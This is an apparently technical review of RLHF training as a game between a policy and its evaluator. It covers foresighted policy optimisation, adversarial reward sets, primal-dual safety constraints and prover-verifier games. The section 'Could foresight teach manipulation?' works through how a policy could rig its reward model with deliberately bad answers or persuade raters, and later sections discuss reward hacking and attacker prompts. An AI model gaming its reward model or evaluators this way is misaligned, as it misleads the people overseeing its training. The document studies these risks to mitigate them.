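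For the language-model experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations with one prompt each. The policy wrote eight short answers per prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions:

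| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result matters most for practice because the lookahead form needs no extra information. The evidence for it is encouraging but weak. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test, or about 0.06 in a two-sided one, and every policy comes from a single training run, so the test doesn't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

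The relaxed form's larger lead may have a simpler explanation. The "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the starting model, and an answer's utility rose with the probability that copy assigned to it. Access to these preferences therefore pulls the policy back towards the starting model, much as a KL penalty would, while the standard run had no explicit penalty. TruthfulQA does not measure agreement with these preferences, and a small model may give fewer false answers simply because training has changed it less. Gauthier and colleagues compared only the three trained policies. Adding the starting model, and a run that used the "true preferences" directly as a reward, would help to separate these explanations.

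Caution may also account for some of the gain. The judge's instructions penalise confident falsehoods, and in several of the published examples the relaxed policy declines to answer, including on two questions that the standard policy got right. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three policies scored about 49%.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit. This assumption failed in the 10-dimensional problem, where the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 checkpoints. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity still gave nearly the same steering direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.96). In the language-model experiment, only the reward model's final linear layer was trainable. That makes the loss convex, but developers normally train far more of the network. Apart from the judging, the experiment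 ran on a laptop in about ten hours.

### Could foresight teach manipulation?

A policy that foresees how its evaluator will learn might steer that learning for its own benefit. Gauthier and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that answers earn a positive bonus when they push the reward model towards overestimating them, and they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model. They also argue informally that the Stackelberg equilibrium is better aligned, because a foresighted policy stays where the reward model is reliable.

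If the reward model is trained with squared-error loss, includes an adjustable constant and has no penalty on its weights, its best fit makes the average score of the policy's answers equal to their average true utility. A policy that anticipates this retraining therefore maximises true utility and gains nothing by distorting the reward model, however crude that model is otherwise.

Bradley-Terry reward models lack this protection because adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged. Suppose people prefer a decent answer M to a reference answer 62% of the time, but prefer a terrible answer D to the same reference only 2% of the time. The reward model has a single parameter w and gives M a score of w, D a score of −w and the reference answer a score of zero.

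A policy that always answers M gets a score of 0.50. If it answers D 9% of the time, the reward model learns how bad D is, and it can lower D's score only by raising M's. After refitting, M scores 0.64 and the policy's average score is 0.525, although its true win rate against the reference answer has fallen from 62% to 57%. If we ignore the KL penalty, a foresighted policy would therefore give some terrible answers to raise its average score. When the policy always answers M, the effective reward of D is −0.50 + 1.53 = 1.03, about twice that of M.

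The reward model overrates D, initially expecting it to win 38% of the time, yet D's exact bonus is positive. D's gradient points the opposite way from M's, so lowering D's score raises the scores of the policy's other answers. The relaxed correction, which is −0.36 for D, counts only an answer's effect on its own score, and honest labels move that score towards the truth. The approximation therefore removes this incentive to manipulate the reward model, and a more accurate version of FPO could bring it back. The check of the steering direction doesn't show whether it would, because it tested replacing the Hessian, not replacing ḡ with the answer's own gradient.

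Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if an agent's choice of actions can change the reward function that it expects to learn. They show that an agent in such a process may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering in order to steer the learning in its favor. By this definition, the example with M and D is riggable even though the raters are honest. Training the reward model only on answers from a fixed policy would prevent the rigging, but it would also give up the benefit of retraining on the policy's new answers.

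All three forms of FPO also assume that people's preferences are fixed. If an answer can persuade raters that it is better than it is, retraining the reward model on their labels will raise the answer's margin. The lookahead estimate would then give the answer a bonus, as if it had been underrated. Ordinary RLHF also rewards persuasive answers once the reward model has learned to score them highly, but foresight would give the policy an incentive to produce them sooner.

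This gives short-sighted training an advantage. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a prediction task in which a wrong prediction makes later targets easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. When they added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best, the learners often began to make the wrong prediction. The loss had not changed, but the outer loop selected learners whose earlier mistakes had made their later targets easier to predict.

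Leaving out the steering term may therefore not be enough to keep a policy short-sighted. A developer who runs several complete RLHF loops and keeps the policy with the highest final reward-model score is also selecting across retraining rounds, and might favour a run that happened to inflate its reward model's scores. Choosing between the runs by fresh human comparisons would at least remove that advantage.

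## Evaluators trained as opponents of the policy

A policy that anticipates retraining can sometimes raise its score by steering a reward model that only tries to predict people's choices. One way to remove that opportunity is to make the evaluator an opponent. An adversarial evaluator picks, from all the rewards consistent with the data, the one under which the policy does worst. The policy's problem is then

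max over π of min over r in R of E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer from π and R is the set of plausible rewards. The average reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all answers, so it is bilinear: linear in the policy for a fixed reward, and linear in the reward for a fixed policy. The KL penalty is convex in π and does not involve r. If R is convex, closed and bounded, and there are finitely many answers, the minimax theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium.

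### Two answers and two candidate rewards

Suppose the data leave two possibilities:

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Without a KL penalty, a policy that answers A with probability p scores p under the first reward and 2(1 − p) under the second. The lower of these scores is highest at p = 2/3, where both equal 2/3. A policy that always gives the same answer scores 0 under one of the two rewards.

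If the adversary must choose one of the two rewards and moves first, the policy can respond with the best answer under that reward and score at least 1. The order of play matters here because a set of two rewards is not convex. If the adversary can also use weighted averages of the two, it puts weight 2/3 on the first reward, which makes both answers worth 2/3, and the order no longer matters. Convexity is a reasonable assumption if every answer's score can vary freely, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores, so the rewards whose loss is below some limit form a convex set. The set of rewards that one neural network can represent is generally not convex.

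Players who take turns switching to their best responses still cycle here, as in matching pennies.

The cautious policy in this example also gives up reward. It earns 2/3 under either reward, while always answering A would earn 1 under the first and always answering B would earn 2 under the second. The guarantee also covers only rewards in the set. If A is actually worth 0 and B is worth 0.5, the policy earns 0.17. With a uniform reference policy, adding a KL penalty with any β below 1.44 leaves the policy at p = 2/3 and changes only the adversary's weights.

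### An adversary that turns into a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, apply this idea to a fixed set of comparisons. Their adversary minimises the reward model's prediction loss plus a multiple α of

E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the second average is over answers from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. The adversary therefore lowers the scores of the policy's answers relative to the baseline's, as far as the comparisons allow.

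Under mild conditions, the two players can provably swap order. The adversary then moves first, and the policy's best response to r is the usual exponential formula, π_r. Writing r in terms of π_r, as DPO does, cancels the log Z terms and leaves −β times the baseline's average of log(π_r / π_ref). The problem becomes minimising the DPO loss plus αβ times the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline answers. This removes the need to train an opponent, and for a tabular policy the combined loss is convex in the logits, which are the log-probabilities up to a constant.

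Their smallest example has three answers and one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The third answer is the worst and appears in no comparison. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their new probabilities. The loss is therefore at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, even if the policy gives the third answer half the time. The supervised term rewards probability on the first answer, so the combined loss is lowest when the policy always gives the first answer.

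The theorem guarantees that after N comparisons, the learned policy's true reward is at most order C²/√N below that of any chosen competitor, where C measures how poorly the data cover the competitor. If C doubles, the same bound requires 16 times as much data. But as with other fixed-reward problems, the data have to cover only one good policy. The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula holds and that the true reward belongs to the class the adversary searches. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) also combines an adversarial evaluator with a fixed dataset.

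### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a learned or hand-written proxy reward. They assume its correlation with the true reward is ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. The set of plausible rewards contains every function with that correlation and a fixed mean and variance under the reference policy. These conditions don't constrain the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the worst case there is unbounded.

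For single answers, the worst case is easy to derive. Let s(y) be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let L(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y).

1. After the same rescaling, every plausible reward has the form ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with s.
2. The policy's gain over the reference policy is the covariance between L and the reward.
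3. The adversary chooses u to point exactly against the part of L that s does not explain.

The policy's guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore

ρ E_π[s] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[s]²),

where χ² is the variance of L under the reference policy, or the coverage C(π) from the transfer bounds minus one.

This set of rewards is not convex, because the average of two different rewards has a lower variance than either. But allowing lower variances makes the set convex without changing the worst case, since the adversary does the most damage at full variance.

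Take the three answers from the first KL example, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The guaranteed gains are:

| Policy | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | −0.94 | 0.14 | 1.50 |
| B 60%, C 40% | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.27 |

The mixture multiplies the reference probabilities by 0, 2 and 4, in proportion to the proxy reward. The adversary has nothing to exploit, because s explains all of L, and any positive correlation guarantees a gain. The mixture is the best policy for every ρ up to about 0.91, above which the best policy is to answer C every time. A developer who assumes a correlation of 0.95 when it is really 0.4 would choose C and could lose almost one standard deviation.

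### How far the correlated-proxy method converges

The closed form removes the inner optimisation, but the policy still has to be trained to maximise the resulting objective. The convergence theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point. For T updates with batches of size N, and n samples used to estimate L, it bounds the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen iteration by terms of order 1/T, 1/N and n^(−1/4). Halving the n^(−1/4) term takes 16 times as many samples.

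For a tabular policy, approximate stationarity is a weaker result than the problem allows. The guaranteed gain is a minimum of linear functions of π, so it is concave and every local maximum is global. But the theorem also assumes a smooth objective, and its proof treats some multipliers in the worst-case reward as fixed when they change with the policy. Where s explains all of L, the square root has a kink and one of those multipliers reaches zero. The best policy in the example with ρ = 0.4 lies there. For a second version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Liu, Sun and Zheng rely on a general result of Jin and colleagues, which again gives only approximate stationarity.

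Their experiments compare the method with ORPO, an earlier algorithm that maximises the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². The language-model task uses a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Higher is better throughout:

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
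| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy has a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, but a lower true reward in three of them. Part of this shortfall may arise because the experimenters chose ORPO's settings using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

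The worst-case columns also show that training did not solve the max-min problem. The reference policy's worst case is zero, so every trained policy does worse than no training by the method's own measure. In the traffic task, the policy trained for ρ = 0.3 had a much better worst case at ρ = 0.9 (−22) than the policy trained for 0.9 (about −9,300), which could not happen with exact solutions. I still take the method seriously as a way to limit damage, but these runs did not achieve the improvement the theorem guarantees.

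### An adversary over preference weights

The reward functions can also stay fixed while the adversary chooses how much each one counts. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), a single policy reads the desired weights in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The training objective is

max over π of min over p of E[w · J(π, w)],

where p is a distribution over weights w, and J lists the policy's average reward on each objective when the prompt asks for w. The adversary's distribution belongs to the Dirichlet family, a standard family of distributions over proportions. Mirror descent shifts it towards the weights on which the current policy scores lowest.

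No fixed distribution of weights suits every task, which motivates the adversarial version. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the range of trade-offs for humour and helpfulness, where sampling near the extremes restored it. The adversarial version gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative.

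The objective is linear in p, but a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions is generally not Dirichlet, so the standard minimax theorem does not apply to this adversary. The adversary also minimizes the policy's score rather than maximizing its shortfall from the best achievable score, so it may keep choosing a trade-off on which no policy can do well. It protects users with unusual priorities but does not protect against errors in the reward model.

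### Constraints as a second player

Safety constraints lead to a very similar game. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least zero. The Lagrangian method adds λ times the safety score to the helpfulness reward and lets a second player choose λ ≥ 0 to minimise the total. When the policy violates the constraint, λ rises and safety gets more weight, so the effective reward changes throughout training even if both reward models are frozen.

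Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that standard primal-dual training, which updates both players by gradient steps, guarantees convergence only on average. They illustrate this with the bilinear game. The comparison is not exact, because in the constrained problem the policy has a KL penalty and only λ has none.

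Their toy problem shows what this difference means. One answer has a helpfulness reward of 1 and the other 0, and the constraint limits the first answer's probability to 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference policy. With β = 0.05, the solution is the reference policy itself, with λ = 1. Both step sizes are 0.6. A linear approximation near the solution gives:

| Update | Change in distance per step |
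|---|---|
| Simultaneous | grows about 2% |
| Alternating, with λ responding to the new policy | shrinks about 1.5% |
| Optimistic | shrinks about 6% |

The simultaneous updates fail because the step for λ is too large for such a weak penalty. They would also converge near the solution with any step below about 0.24, but optimism allows larger steps and faster convergence here.

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the optimistic method's last policy and last λ converge linearly when the updates are exact and act on whole distributions. They assume that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, which keeps λ bounded, and that the reference policy gives every answer positive probability.

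The proof for neural networks establishes convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood includes the error of each update divided by p_min², where p_min is the smallest probability that a policy gives any answer. For the 50-token answer of the earlier examples, 1/p_min² is about 10^30, so the bound is of no practical use for text. The proof also treats the set of policies as convex, although the paper assumes only that the set of parameters is convex.

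The language-model experiment deliberately used step sizes large enough to destabilise the standard method. The optimistic version ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores, according to the reward models used in training. This is evidence that the optimistic version tolerates large steps, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned standard method.

A developer can also avoid the second player. For a fixed λ, the best policy has the exponential form, and substituting it leaves a convex function of λ alone. The developer can minimise that function first, searching over one number per constraint, and then train the policy once with a fixed reward. Li, Ju and Shroff object that a network may be unable to represent the exponential policy, in which case the chosen λ may be slightly wrong.

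### Provers and verifiers

In a prover-verifier game, the evaluator (the verifier) judges whether an answer is correct, and the policy (the prover) tries to convince it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, study yes-or-no problems in which the prover always argues for "yes" and the verifier tries to be right. The paper assumes that at least one available verifier is both complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever "yes" is correct, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when "yes" is wrong.

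Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on who commits to a strategy first:

| Order of play | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before seeing the problem | Yes | Yes |
| Both together, before seeing the problem | Yes | No |
| Prover first | No | No |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing | No | No |

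When the verifier leads, it can adopt a sound and complete rule, and the prover's best response is then to supply valid proofs. With simultaneous play, a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends useless ones are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone.

When the prover leads, it does best by revealing nothing. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes", and the prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier assigns "yes" zero probability whenever the correct answer is "no", which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier assigns "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the loss is 0.69.

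Anil and colleagues prove convergence of gradient methods only for a toy problem in which the prover transmits one bit. For the verifier-first version, their proof covers only nearby starting points. In their experiments on two algorithmic tasks, the trained verifiers stayed reliable even when the experimenters froze them and optimised messages to fool them.

Later work on language models keeps the favourable order. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), the verifier leads, but it needs to be sound only against provers from the same model family. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) approximates an equilibrium by alternating between the two sides, restarting each from its base model in every round. Fixing the verifier gives stronger guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the Self-Proving Models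 of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a hand-specified verifier is sound against every prover and only the prover learns.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) study a related game in which an attacker learns to write prompts that disguise requests, a defender learns to answer them, and a separate model judges the results. They avoid a zero-sum payoff because it would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. They show that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium with KL penalties and tabular policies. The defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker writes it, so the influence is one-way, as in SLHF.

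That result describes where training should end but not how fast it gets there. No proof from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a rate at which a jointly trained prover and verifier reach a sound protocol.
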